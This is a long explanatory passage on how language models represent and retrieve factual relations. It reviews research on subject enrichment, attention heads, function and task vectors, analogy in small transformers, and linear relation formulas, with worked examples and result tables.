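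The model first enriches its representation of the subject. Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the subject's last token and took the 50 highest-ranked tokens. For *Iron Man* in GPT-2 XL, these included *Marvel*, *Ultron*, *armor* and *Stark*. The researchers checked how many of the 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with 4.1% in GPT-2 XL for the average of the subject's starting vectors.

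To find out which components add this information, they set the outputs of either the feed-forward networks or attention to zero in ten consecutive layers at the subject's last token. Zeroing the early feed-forward networks reduced the share of related words by about 88%, while zeroing attention reduced it by less than 30%.

The second and third steps bring the relation and then the answer to the last token. Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last token to certain earlier positions, over several layers at a time. Blocking the words outside the subject, such as "is owned by", lowered the probability of the right answer by 35–45%, most strongly in earlier layers. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%, most strongly in later layers. The last token therefore seems to receive the relation first and then use it to query the subject.

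They next decoded each update to the last token separately. In GPT-2 XL, the top token of an attention update matched the model's final answer in at least one layer for 68.2% of the statements, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward updates. When the answer ranked first in an attention update, it ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own state, so attention does more here than pass on the subject's most prominent association.

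Enrichment was also necessary for this step. When Geva and colleagues fed the attention heads the subject's states from early layers, extraction fell by up to 50%. In 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, they found the link from subject to answer in the weights of a single attention head. This suggests that attention heads store some facts as well as moving information around.

### Several partial answers

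Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, took a closer look at what reaches the last token in Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They calculated how much each component adds directly to the logit of each possible answer, and split the contribution of every attention head by the token it came from. They found four kinds of contribution:

- Subject heads read facts about the subject, whatever the question. Some still raise *basketball* for "Michael Jordan is from the country of".
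- Relation heads read the relation and raise many possible answers. For "has the capital city", they raise many cities, with little regard to the country.
- Mixed heads do both.
- Feed-forward networks at the last token also raise many possible answers to the relation, without favouring the right one.

For the capital of Germany, the first kind of contribution might raise the scores of *Berlin*, *German* and *Rhine*, and the second those of *Berlin*, *London* and *Rome*. Only *Berlin* is in both groups, so it has the highest total when the model adds the contributions, even if no single component ranks it first.

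Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the principle with divisibility by 6. A model could memorize every multiple of 6, or it could add 1 point if a number is even, add 1 if it is a multiple of 3, and subtract 1.5. The total is positive only if both conditions hold.

The study also tested the relation heads by replacing their outputs with those from prompts about other subjects. Average performance didn't fall, which supports the claim that these heads don't depend on the subject. But preliminary results suggested that this independence is weaker in larger models. The study used a small, handwritten set of facts and counted a fact as known if the answer was among the model's top ten predicted tokens.

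### Do the three accounts conflict?

Chughtai and colleagues found that late feed-forward networks don't favour the right answer, while Merullo and colleagues found that one of them turned *Poland* into *Warsaw*. The logit calculation above shows how both can be true. A network that raises the logits of all capitals equally can bring *Warsaw* to the top if *Warsaw* already had the highest logit of any capital. The Pythia results also help fill the gap in the transfer test, because the feed-forward contributions varied little from one subject to another, as we would expect if the networks add nearly the same vector each time.

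Researchers disagree about where the link between Poland and Warsaw comes from. According to Geva and colleagues, early layers add *Warsaw* to the state for *Poland*, and attention extracts it. Merullo and colleagues argue that attention copies *Poland* to the last token, where a late feed-forward network converts it to *Warsaw*.

The China experiment doesn't settle this. Layers 0 to 17 processed the nonsense text normally, so early feed-forward networks could have enriched *China* with *Beijing* before the update vector was added. The logit lens can also miss this kind of enrichment, since *Warsaw* may rank second when the top token is *Poland*. A better test would prevent the enrichment of *China* and then check whether the update vector still produces *Beijing*.

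The models may also use both routes. Merullo and colleagues suggest that when enrichment isn't possible, attention copies the plain subject and later layers then have to apply the function. They say it is unclear how and when the two mechanisms interact. The prompts also differed, since Merullo and colleagues used questions with a worked example and the other two groups used unfinished statements.

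Work on newer models suggests that the roles of attention and feed-forward networks vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compared several model families by intervening on both. In GPT-type models, early feed-forward networks played a key role, as Geva and colleagues had found. In models based on Alibaba's Qwen, factual associations were more concentrated in attention. An explanation based on GPT-2 therefore may not apply to every transformer. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) examined questions with several right answers, and notes that earlier research had mainly studied facts with a single answer.

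*MicroLens* (2026) also found the argument appearing before the answer, in a more recent model and on a harder task. It gave Gemma-3-4B-it, a small model from Google, prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which require two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Across 25 American cities, the state became readable at the last token in an earlier layer than the capital in 92% of cases. The median layer was 23 for the state and 27 for the capital, out of 34. Many of the model's wrong answers were the state instead of its capital, such as *Florida* for Tampa.

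For 51 cities in other countries, however, the capital appeared at the same layer as the country or an earlier one in 77% of cases. The model may have memorized a direct link from city to capital, in which case it answers the same kind of question in two different ways. Even for the American cities, the order in which the tokens appear doesn't show that the model gets from Texas to Austin by adding a fixed vector.

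*MicroLens* also describes an earlier intervention on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Replacing the model's internal representation of *Texas* with that of *California* changed its answer from *Austin* to *Sacramento*. The model therefore uses the state as an intermediate step, but this result too is compatible with many ways of getting from a state to its capital.

### Training a transformer on two matched sets

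It is hard to tell why pretrained models learn to add vectors, because nobody can fully control the text they learn from. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on an artificial world with two matched sets of entities. The sets are like countries and capitals, except that the entities have no meaning beyond their relations.

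Suppose that the first set contains A, B and C, and the second contains A′, B′ and C′. Every ordered pair in the first set gets a random relation label, and the matching pair in the second set gets the same label. If the label from A to B is r₁, the label from A′ to B′ is also r₁. The training data contains three kinds of facts:

- basic facts, such as A, r₁, B
- two-step facts, such as A, r₁, r₂, C, where r₁ leads from A to B and r₂ from B to C
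- correspondences, such as A, f, A′, where f is a special token that means "the counterpart of".

By default, each set has ten entities, and there are 10,000 relation labels. Minegishi and colleagues held back 10% of the two-step facts and 10% of the correspondences. To predict a missing correspondence, such as C, f, C′, the model has to infer that C and C′ play the same role in their sets. The default setup has only ten correspondences, so they held back just one, though they also tested larger sets.

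The main model had one layer, one attention head and vectors of 128 numbers. It first memorized the training facts, then learned to answer unseen two-step questions, and only later learned to complete unseen correspondences.

### How addition develops during training

Minegishi and colleagues followed three quantities to find out how the model does this. The first is Dirichlet energy, the sum of the squared distances between counterparts:

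|**A** − **A′**|² + |**B** − **B′**|² + |**C** − **C′**|²

Low energy means each entity's embedding is near its counterpart's. The energy fell substantially before the model began to complete unseen correspondences. In plots of the embeddings, the two sets started in unrelated arrangements and ended in matching ones.

However, low energy isn't the same as a good parallelogram. Two pairs that both have the offset (3, 0) form a perfect parallelogram, but their energy is 9 + 9 = 18. If the offsets are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the energy is only 2, even though the offsets are at right angles. The energy also depends on the length of the vectors, which can keep growing after the model has learned the task.

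The second quantity is how strongly the token f attends to the entity before it, which also tended to rise before performance improved. This matters because the model predicts at the position of f, and only attention can bring information about A there. The residual stream then adds that information to the vector for f.

The third quantity comes closest to the parallelogram rule. It is the cosine between the vector for f and the difference between target and source:

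cos(**A′** − **A**, **f**)

If this cosine is high for every pair, then **A** + **f** points roughly towards **A′**, and **B** + **f** towards **B′**. The cosine rose together with performance, both for correspondences in the training data and for unseen ones. **A′** comes from the output matrix and **A** from the table of starting vectors, whereas word2vec analogies use a single table. The result is still very similar to a shared offset, supplied by a token the model has learned.

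### When the analogy fails to emerge

Two-step reasoning was fairly robust in these experiments, but analogy was not. Several changes prevented or delayed it without doing the same to two-step reasoning:

| Change | Two-step questions | Unseen correspondences |
|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay (1.0) | learned | not learned |
| 90% of correspondences held back | little effect | not learned |
| Many basic facts removed | still robust | eventually not learned |
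| Vectors of 512 numbers | better | harder to learn |

Weight decay pulls a model's weights towards zero during training and often helps the model generalize. Moderate values of 0.01 and 0.1 made analogy appear earlier, but a value of 1.0 prevented it, so small weights alone can't explain why the model learns the matching arrangement.

The number of relation labels also mattered. With ten entities, each set has 90 ordered pairs. With 10,000 labels, nearly every pair has its own label, which helps identify an entity's role. With 100 labels, many pairs share one, and analogy didn't emerge. With 1,000 labels, the model learned the analogy and later lost it. The energy rose again as this happened, so the arrangement of the embeddings seems to have broken down while the model continued to fit its training data.

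Models with vectors of 64 numbers almost never learned the analogy, while those with 128 or 256 were more successful. Deeper models also did badly at first, but a better learning rate fixed this. Accuracy on the analogy got steadily worse when Minegishi and colleagues changed some of the labels in the second set at random, so that the two sets no longer matched exactly. Real countries and capitals match far less neatly than these artificial sets. A version without the special token f could still learn the analogy, though less accurately.

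### From the small model to Gemma 2

To look for a similar process in pretrained models, Minegishi and colleagues gave the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 a puzzle in the prompt. Relation *a* takes entity 1 to entity 2, and relation *b* takes entity 1 to entity 3. Relation *a* also takes entity 6 to entity 4, and *b* takes entity 6 to entity 7. If 1 corresponds to 6, what does 3 correspond to? The answer is 7, and the smaller model assigned it a probability of 74%.

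The model's answer depended heavily on the puzzle's wording. When the prompt used bare digits instead of marked entities, the probability of 7 fell to 9%, and the model preferred 6. The model doesn't seem to have a general ability to match structures.

In the successful version, the energy between the hidden states of corresponding entities fell in the later layers, and the probability of the right answer rose at about the same point. The change that the small model went through during training thus seems to happen from layer to layer in Gemma. Llama models gave similar results, as did the larger Gemma 2 on E-KAR, a set of 868 multiple-choice analogies in ordinary language.

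These tests measure distances between states, and the small model's results show that counterparts can move closer together without sharing an offset. The results for Gemma are therefore weaker evidence of vector addition than those for the small model. Minegishi and colleagues also acknowledge that several of their claims about mechanisms rest mainly on correlations, and that stronger tests would change the relevant states directly. Merullo and colleagues changed states directly, but in a model that had already finished training.

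### Similar entities, same answers

*Feature Resemblance* (Xu, Yan and Zhang, 2026) presents a related theory of how a model might transfer a fact between similar entities. In one example, the paper trains a model on the facts that chairs and sofas are both used for resting and that a sofa is furniture, then tests whether the model concludes that a chair is furniture.

In a much simplified transformer, learning a shared property provably pushes the internal vectors for *chair* and *sofa* into nearly the same direction. The model combines the entity's vector with the relation's vector in a weighted sum, so two entities with similar vectors get similar answers. Once the model learns the category of *sofa*, it gives the same category for *chair*.

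In the theory, transfer depends on the order of training. If the model learns that a chair and a sofa are both for resting before it learns that a sofa is furniture, the transfer works. If it first learns that a chair is for resting and a sofa is furniture, and then that a sofa is also for resting, the vectors stay almost at right angles and the transfer fails. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3-8B on facts like these, it reached the intended conclusion 75% of the time when the category facts came last, 34% when the similarity came last, and 84% when it was trained on everything together.

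This mechanism brings entities together instead of keeping them a fixed offset apart. It therefore suits relations where many words share an answer. Those are the relations for which GPT-2 Medium did not show the argument-then-answer pattern.

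## What is a function vector, and how does it differ from an offset?

The vector that Merullo and colleagues moved from a question about Poland to a text about China came from a feed-forward network and worked in the last layers of GPT-2 Medium. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a different kind, called a function vector, which comes from attention heads and works best in much earlier layers. Adding a function vector to a hidden state can make a model give antonyms, capitals or French translations without any examples of the task.

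They started with a cruder vector. They gave GPT-J prompts with worked examples of antonyms, averaged the last token's hidden state at layer 12, and added this average to the last token's state in a prompt that contained only a new word. GPT-J then gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time. But a hidden state also contains a lot of information unrelated to the task, so they looked for the components that carry information about the task.

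### Building the vector from attention heads

The method has seven steps:

1. Write prompts with ten worked examples of a task and a new question word. Keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly.
2. Run 100 of these prompts and average each attention head's output at the last token.
3. Scramble the examples in other prompts, so that *France* goes with *Tokyo* and *Italy* with *Lima*. The right answer usually becomes less likely.
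4. Run a scrambled prompt again, but replace one head's output with its average from step 2. The increase in the probability of the right answer is the head's causal effect.
5. Repeat this for every head, average the effects over many prompts and tasks, and select the heads with the largest averages.
6. Add up the selected heads' average outputs for one task. This sum is the function vector for that task.
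7. Add the function vector to the last token's hidden state in a new prompt, at a single layer.

In symbols, the function vector for task t is

**v**ₜ = Σ **ā**ₜ

where **ā**ₜ is a head's average output on task t, and the sum runs over the selected heads. The heads are the same for every task, but their average outputs differ.

If replacing one head's output raises the probability of *Paris* on a scrambled prompt from 10% to 15%, that head's effect is 0.05. The largest average effect of any head in GPT-J was about 0.053, so no head restores the task by itself. Todd and colleagues used 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads because adding more made little difference for most tasks. At the last token, these heads attend mainly to the answers in the worked examples.

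The selected heads are in different layers, and each normally adds its output in its own layer. In GPT-J, adding each head's average output in its original layer worked about as well as adding the sum of those averages in a single layer.

### How much of the task the vector restores

Todd and colleagues tested GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and three sizes of Llama 2 on more than 40 tasks. Their main results are averages over six of those tasks: antonyms, capitalization, capitals, English to French, past tense and plurals. They added the vector about a third of the way through each model's layers, in prompts with no examples and in prompts with scrambled examples.

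| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Scrambled examples | Scrambled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These scores count only questions that the model answers correctly with ten proper examples, so they measure how much of its existing ability the vector restores. The scores for scrambled prompts start high, probably because even mismatched examples show what kind of answer is expected, such as a capital. Adding the average hidden state at the same layer gave GPT-J a score of only 9.5% without examples. On 34 further tasks, GPT-J scored 46.1% with function vectors, and Llama 2 70B scored 74.2%.

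Scores varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On prompts without examples, GPT-J's vector for capitals scored 83.2% and its vector for the past tense only 19.7%. GPT-J's vectors for synonyms, film-review sentiment and athletes' sports had little effect.

The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed "The word x can be understood as a synonym for" with an antonym 2.4% of the time without the antonym vector and 52.7% of the time with it. For example, with the vector it gave *correct* as a synonym for *erroneous*. In this test, Todd and colleagues added the vector again for every word the model generated. The French vector sometimes made GPT-J continue the whole text in French, so it contains more than the translation of single words.

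### The work of the later layers

Adding an offset between word embeddings is supposed to lead directly from *France* to *Paris*, without further computation. Todd and colleagues add a function vector to the state of the prompt's last token, which is a colon in their standard prompts, rather than to the state of the question word. Most of the model's layers still run after the vector is added.

They added the vectors at different depths to find out whether those layers matter. Accuracy was highest when the vectors were added in the early and middle layers. It dropped sharply about two thirds of the way up, to nearly zero in the last layers. In Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers, the drop came after layer 48.

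The residual stream makes this informative. If **h** is the final hidden state without the vector, then the final state with it is

**h** + **v** + changes in what the later layers add

The term **v** is the same whichever layer the vector is added to. When the vector is added near the end of the network, few layers remain to respond, so **v** acts almost alone, and it has very little effect. If we ignore the rescaling of the state before the output matrix, most of the effect of adding the vector in an early layer must therefore come from how the later layers respond. The update vectors of Merullo and colleagues worked in the late layers instead, as expected if they directly raise the logits of possible answers.

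The words whose log probability rises most when a function vector is added also depend on the question. When Todd and colleagues added the capital vector to GPT-J's state for South Africa, the log probability of *Pret*, the first token of *Pretoria*, rose by 4.7. The next largest gains were for the first tokens of Johannesburg, Durban, Cape Town and Kimberley, while *London* gained only 1.3. For Syria, the five largest gains were all for Syrian cities, with *Damascus* highest at 4.9, and *London* gained 2.2.

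Fixed changes to the logits can't produce this pattern. *Pret* gained 3.4 more than *London* for South Africa, so with fixed changes it would also gain 3.4 more for Syria. *London* gained 2.2 there, so *Pret* would gain 5.6, which would put it ahead of *Damascus*, but it wasn't among the top five. Todd and colleagues published such lists for only a few questions, but the lists are strong evidence that the later layers combine the vector with the question.

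### Antonyms and the days of the week

A fixed offset can't turn *hot* into *cold* and also *cold* into *hot* unless both words have the same vector. Yet a single function vector produced the right antonym 48.2% of the time in GPT-J.

Fixed changes to the logits could not explain this. Suppose that without the vector, GPT-J repeats the question word, giving *hot* a logit 2 higher than *cold* when the question is *hot*, and the reverse when it is *cold*. To correct both answers, the vector must raise *cold* by more than 2 relative to *hot* in the first case, and *hot* by more than 2 relative to *cold* in the second. No fixed change can do both, so the model must use the vector differently for the two words.

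Todd and colleagues also extracted vectors for "next item" and "previous item" from a mixture of days, months, letters and numbers. Without a vector, GPT-J output *Sunday* for *Sunday* and *December* for *December*. The "next" vector changed these outputs to *Monday* and *January*, and the "previous" vector changed them to *Saturday* and *November*. With the "next" vector, the output for *z* was *a*. Adding the vectors made accuracy on both tasks much higher in GPT-J and all three Llama 2 models.

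These results rule out a fixed offset from one word to another, but they don't show what the later layers compute. The model might look up each pair of antonyms separately, with the vector only selecting which kind of pair to look up.

### Decoding the vector into words

The logit lens can decode the function vector itself into tokens. GPT-J's vector for capitals gives *Moscow*, *Bangkok*, *Paris*, *London* and *Madrid*, and its past-tense vector gives words like *received* and *changed*. The antonym vector gives words that suggest reversal, including *negate* and *counterpart*. The French vector gives meaningless fragments.

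To test whether these words explain the effect, Todd and colleagues trained new vectors to decode to the same probabilities as the function vectors. One version had to match only the 100 most likely tokens, and the other had to match all 50,000 or so. They then replaced the function vectors with the new ones in GPT-J prompts without examples.

| Task | Function vector | Matches top 100 tokens | Matches all tokens |
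|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalization | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Capitals | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plurals | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

The top 100 words are not enough for most tasks. Matching all the tokens preserves most of the effect for antonyms and capitalization, and nearly all of it for French, whose top tokens look like nonsense. So information about these tasks can be spread over small differences between thousands of unlikely words. For the past tense and plurals, matching all the tokens adds only a few points. For capital cities, matching all the tokens scored lower than matching the top 100, though both scores varied widely between runs.

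The remaining loss is harder to interpret. GPT-J's hidden states have 4,096 numbers, far fewer than its vocabulary has tokens, so a perfect match to all the probabilities should nearly determine the vector's direction. But the matches were only very close, and a vector can match the probabilities closely while having larger errors in directions that hardly affect them. The decoder also rescales a state before applying the output matrix, so matching the probabilities doesn't determine the vector's length, and a vector with the right direction could still fail because its length is wrong.

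*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies the same gap in newer models, including Gemma 2 and Mistral, and likewise argues that function vectors act in ways the logit lens doesn't reveal.

### A parallelogram made of tasks

Function vectors may obey the parallelogram rule among themselves. Todd and colleagues used lists of words such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". One task is to copy the first word (*Italy*), another is to copy the last (*France*), and a third is to name the capital of the first country (*Rome*). They combined the function vectors for these three tasks to get a vector for a fourth, naming the capital of the last country (*Paris*):

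last capital = last copy + first capital − first copy

The subtraction should remove "first" and "copy", leaving "last" and "capital". For five of the eight tasks tested, the table compares this sum with a function vector extracted directly from examples of the fourth task. The scores cover all questions, including those the model gets wrong when given ten examples.

| Task, on the last word | GPT-J, ten examples | GPT-J, direct vector | GPT-J, sum | Llama 2 70B, direct vector | Llama 2 70B, sum |
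|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 32% | 15% | 60% | 91% | 94% |
| First letter, capitalized | 75% | 76% | 95% | 60% | 68% |
| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% | 93% | 94% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% | 43% | 47% |
| French translation | 45% | 16% | 6% | 13% | 17% |

In Llama 2 70B, the sum did at least as well as the direct vector on all eight tasks. GPT-J gave the right capital almost twice as often with the sum as with ten examples, perhaps because the examples don't make it clear enough that only the last country matters. Results were less consistent in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, where the direct vector scored 73% on capitals and the sum only 37%.

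Todd and colleagues suggest that the sums work because the model chooses a word from the list in one operation and transforms it in another. A sum can score well by triggering the right computation, even if the four vectors don't form an exact parallelogram. In GPT-J, the sum often did this better than the direct vector, so the two can't have been the same.

### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, independently found a similar effect with whole hidden states. Their prompts looked like "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the correct answer is *Yellow*. They argue that the early layers compress the examples into a single vector at the last arrow, and that the later layers apply this vector to *Corn*.

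A state taken from that prompt could already contain the answer, because the arrow can attend to *Corn*. Hendel and colleagues therefore ended the prompt with an unrelated word, such as *Plum*, and saved the arrow's state at a middle layer. They then ran the short prompt "Corn →" and replaced the arrow's state at that layer with the saved one. This prompt had no examples, but later layers could still get information about *Corn* through attention.

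Across 18 tasks and seven models (LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia, with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters), this preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy that the models reached with the examples in the prompt. Without the saved state, they reached 10–20%. The method differs from the one in Todd and colleagues' study, where average hidden states scored much lower, at 9.5%. Hendel and colleagues replaced the state instead of adding to it, and chose the best layer for each model on separate questions.

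In a second experiment, they left the examples in the prompt but inserted a task vector for a different task.

| Examples in the prompt | Inserted task vector | Accuracy on the prompt's task, without insertion | Accuracy on the inserted task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Convert to upper case | 92% | 77% |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 95% | 78% |
| Present to past | Present to *-ing* form | 96% | 95% |

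The later layers could still attend to the original examples, but the model mostly followed the inserted vector. The vectors were also fairly stable. In LLaMA 7B, 50 vectors for the same task, each computed from different examples and a different final word, were closer to one another than to vectors for other tasks.

### Which heads matter for in-context learning

Before function vectors, the leading explanation for in-context learning was induction heads, which continue repeated text by copying. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that these heads play a major role even in large models and in tasks beyond literal copying.

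Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two explanations in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head an induction score, which measures how strongly it attends to the token it should copy in a repeated random sequence, and a function-vector score, which is the causal effect from Todd and colleagues' method. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores. But heads that scored high on one usually scored well on the other too, so removing induction heads also tends to remove some that carry function vectors.

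Yin and Steinhardt separated these effects by disabling the top induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling the induction heads lowered accuracy on tasks with ten examples only slightly, about as much as disabling random heads. Disabling the function-vector heads lowered it substantially, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head had similar effects.

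The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because a head's function-vector score measures how much it improves answers, while its induction score measures only where it attends. To reduce this advantage, Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads on 26 tasks and measured the damage on 19 others.

Much of the disagreement with earlier work comes from how researchers measure in-context learning. The 2022 study measured the benefit of a longer context by comparing how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. Disabling induction heads reduces that benefit more than disabling function-vector heads does, at least in models with more than 345 million parameters.

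Checkpoints from the training of seven Pythia models suggest that the two kinds of head are related. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores that later fell, while no head changed in the opposite direction, so induction may be a step towards function vectors. Accuracy on tasks with examples in the prompt began to rise when the induction heads appeared, long before the function-vector heads did, so induction may account for the early improvement.

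### Limits of a single vector

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed only if the model is nearly as accurate with the vector as with examples, and more accurate than with neither. The vectors of Hendel and colleagues roughly meet this standard on average. GPT-J's function vector for the past tense doesn't, because with it the model correctly answers only 19.7% of the questions that it gets right with examples.

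Both 2023 studies mostly used simple tasks with short answers. Hendel and colleagues required single-token answers, and they note that harder problems, such as arithmetic reasoning, may need more than one vector. They don't explain how the model forms or uses the vector.

One possible explanation is that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt, as *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures. If so, the vector acts somewhat like one blended example. That may be enough when every example follows the same simple rule, but blending would lose information if the task required remembering many arbitrary pairs.

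It is also unclear whether an instruction gives the same vector as a set of examples. Kang, Wu and Lu (2026) made a related comparison in GPT-J in *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-Tuned Function Vectors*. They took the hidden state from a prompt that only names the task, such as "Plural", and added five times that state to the model. Averaged over the same six tasks as before, this raised accuracy without examples from 5.1% to 18.0%, while function vectors raised it to 42.3%. Also subtracting the state for an opposing word, such as "Singular", raised accuracy only slightly further, to 18.5%. But a single word is a very short instruction, and the two vectors came from different methods, so the gap in accuracy doesn't show that instructions and examples produce different vectors.

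### Fine-tuning function vectors

Kang and colleagues also improved function vectors by training them. They kept all the model's weights fixed and adjusted only the vector, to reduce

cross-entropy + λ|**v**|

The cross-entropy is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability, and the second term keeps the vector short. Training with this loss raised GPT-J's accuracy on the same six tasks from 42.3% to 75.2%. An existing method, which subtracts a general average from the original vectors and needs no such training, reached 45.7%.

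This training needed only about 20 word pairs for some relations, the number the paper describes as enough, but it used many more for others. The original vectors also came from a separate, larger set of pairs. Starting from random numbers instead of a function vector tended to give worse results, so the attention heads seem to supply a useful starting point. Still, a trained vector is weaker evidence about how the model normally works, because training can find directions that the model never uses by itself.

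The fine-tuned vectors also made GPT-J's internal activity agree better with people's judgements of which relations are alike. In one experiment, the correlation was 0.61 without a vector, 0.67 with function vectors and 0.83 with fine-tuned ones. In another, the correlation rose from 0.42 without a vector to 0.78 with function vectors, and fine-tuning added only 0.01. Some of the improvement over the plain model may be automatic, because if word pairs with the same relation received the same vector, any vector would make their activity more similar.

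### Mixing relations to solve an analogy

Kang and colleagues then used 118 fine-tuned vectors as ingredients for new relations. Suppose the analogy is "nose is to scent as antenna is to what?" They add each of the 118 vectors in turn while the model processes *nose*, and record the probability that it answers *scent*. If **p** is the list of these probabilities, the weights are

**w** = A softmax(**p**) + **b**

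and the composite function vector is

**v** = w₁**v**₁ + w₂**v**₂ + … + w₁₁₈**v**₁₁₈

They add this vector when the model processes *antenna*. The softmax function replaces each probability p with eᵖ and divides by the total, so the results sum to 1. The matrix A and the vector **b** are the same for all analogies, and Kang and colleagues trained them on 2,430 analogy problems.

Softmax does little to separate the relations here. Even if one vector made *scent* certain and the other 117 made it impossible, softmax would give the best relation e / (e + 117), or 2.3%, and each of the others 0.8%. The trained matrix A must therefore be mainly responsible for picking out the relevant relations.

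They tested the composite vectors on 40 analogies between distant subjects, such as "blindness is to sight as poverty is to wealth", and on 374 questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. An answer counted as correct if it was among the model's top five. The table gives the gains, in percentage points, over the same models without a composite vector.

| Model | Distant analogies | SAT analogies |
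|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 20.5 | 12.9 |
| GPT-J | 12 or 19 | 18.6 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 14.5 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 16.5 | 6.1 |

The paper reports a gain of 19% for GPT-J on distant analogies, but it also reports a rise from 49% to 61%, which is 12 points. GPT-2 started at 22.5% on the distant analogies and 19.8% on the SAT, while Llama 3.1 started at 57.5% and 52.7%. There are only 40 distant analogies, so each is worth 2.5 points, and Llama 3.1's gain is about seven more correct answers. The vectors made little difference on easier analogies, such as "blindness is to sight as deafness is to hearing".

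The unaided models weren't trained on the 2,430 practice problems, so some of the gain may come from practice with the format. Kang and colleagues say the test relations don't overlap with the 118 relations. But *blindness* and *sight* look like opposites, and three of the 118 are versions of "opposite". For such questions, the method may be selecting a known relation more than constructing a new one.

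### Above, to the right, and both

Spatial relations are a cleaner test, because "above right" combines "above" and "right". In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) applied the method to two models that accept images and text, OpenFlamingo-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B. They made images of a central object with other objects above, below, left and right of it, plus one unrelated object. The model was given an image and the name of the central object, and had to name the object in the correct position.

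They extracted a function vector for each of the four directions from its ten most influential heads, then fine-tuned it on images without worked examples. On objects that had not appeared in training, Qwen3-VL scored 21.3% with four examples in the prompt, 23.3% with the original vectors and 72.2% with the fine-tuned ones. OpenFlamingo scored 9.4%, 11% and 13.6% in the same three conditions. Fine-tuning used 1,000 images, far more data than the four examples in a prompt.

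For diagonal directions, Fu and colleagues used a simpler weighting rule than Kang's, with no trained matrix. They take one example of the new relation, add each of the four vectors in turn, and record the probability of the right object. Each weight is that probability divided by the sum of all four:

wₜ = pₜ / (p_above + p_below + p_left + p_right)

Suppose that the example object is above and to the right, and that the probabilities are 0.30 for "above", 0.24 for "right" and 0.03 for each of the other two. They sum to 0.60, so the composite vector is

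0.5 **above** + 0.4 **right** + 0.05 **below** + 0.05 **left**

The model then receives this vector with a new image, and no longer sees the example. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 such problems.

| Model | Four examples in the prompt | Composite vector |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-4B | 8.1% | 16.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 28.7% | 45.1% |

The composite vectors also beat prompts with one example or none. OpenFlamingo's score doubled, but each image contains five objects besides the central one, so picking one at random would be right 20% of the time. Qwen3-VL's 45.1% is well above that, which makes it better evidence that a weighted sum of two directions can represent the diagonal between them. Fu and colleagues suggest that fixed weights, such as half "above" and half "right", might do even better, but they wanted the model to infer the mixture from an example.

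## When does a relation need a matrix instead of a vector?

Function vectors leave much of the work to a model's later layers. A more ambitious idea is to replace those layers with one short formula for each relation, which turns the vector for a subject, such as France, into the vector for its answer, such as *Paris*. The parallelogram rule is the simplest formula of this kind:

**o** = **s** + **v**

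Here **s** is the subject's vector, **o** is the answer's vector, and **v** is the same for every subject. The next simplest formula multiplies the subject's vector by a matrix W before it adds anything:

**o** = W**s** + **b**

The offset is a special case, because one possible W (the identity matrix) leaves every vector unchanged.

### What the matrix adds

Suppose that the first coordinate of a country's vector represents how far north it is, and the second represents its language:

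Mexico = (2, 1), Chile = (−3, 1), Portugal = (3, −1), Brazil = (−2, −1)

The two languages differ along the first coordinate instead, with Spanish at (2, 5) and Portuguese at (−2, 5). The average offset from country to language is (0, 5), which gives these results:

| Country | Country + (0, 5) | Nearest language |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | (2, 6) | Spanish |
| Chile | (−3, 6) | Portuguese |
| Portugal | (3, 4) | Spanish |
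| Brazil | (−2, 4) | Portuguese |

Only two of the four are right, which is no better than guessing. Applying a matrix that turns (x, y) into (2y, 0) and then adding the same (0, 5) gets all four exactly right. The matrix discards the latitude, moves the language to the first coordinate and doubles it. This removes the difference between Mexico and Chile, so they can have the same answer even though their original vectors differ.

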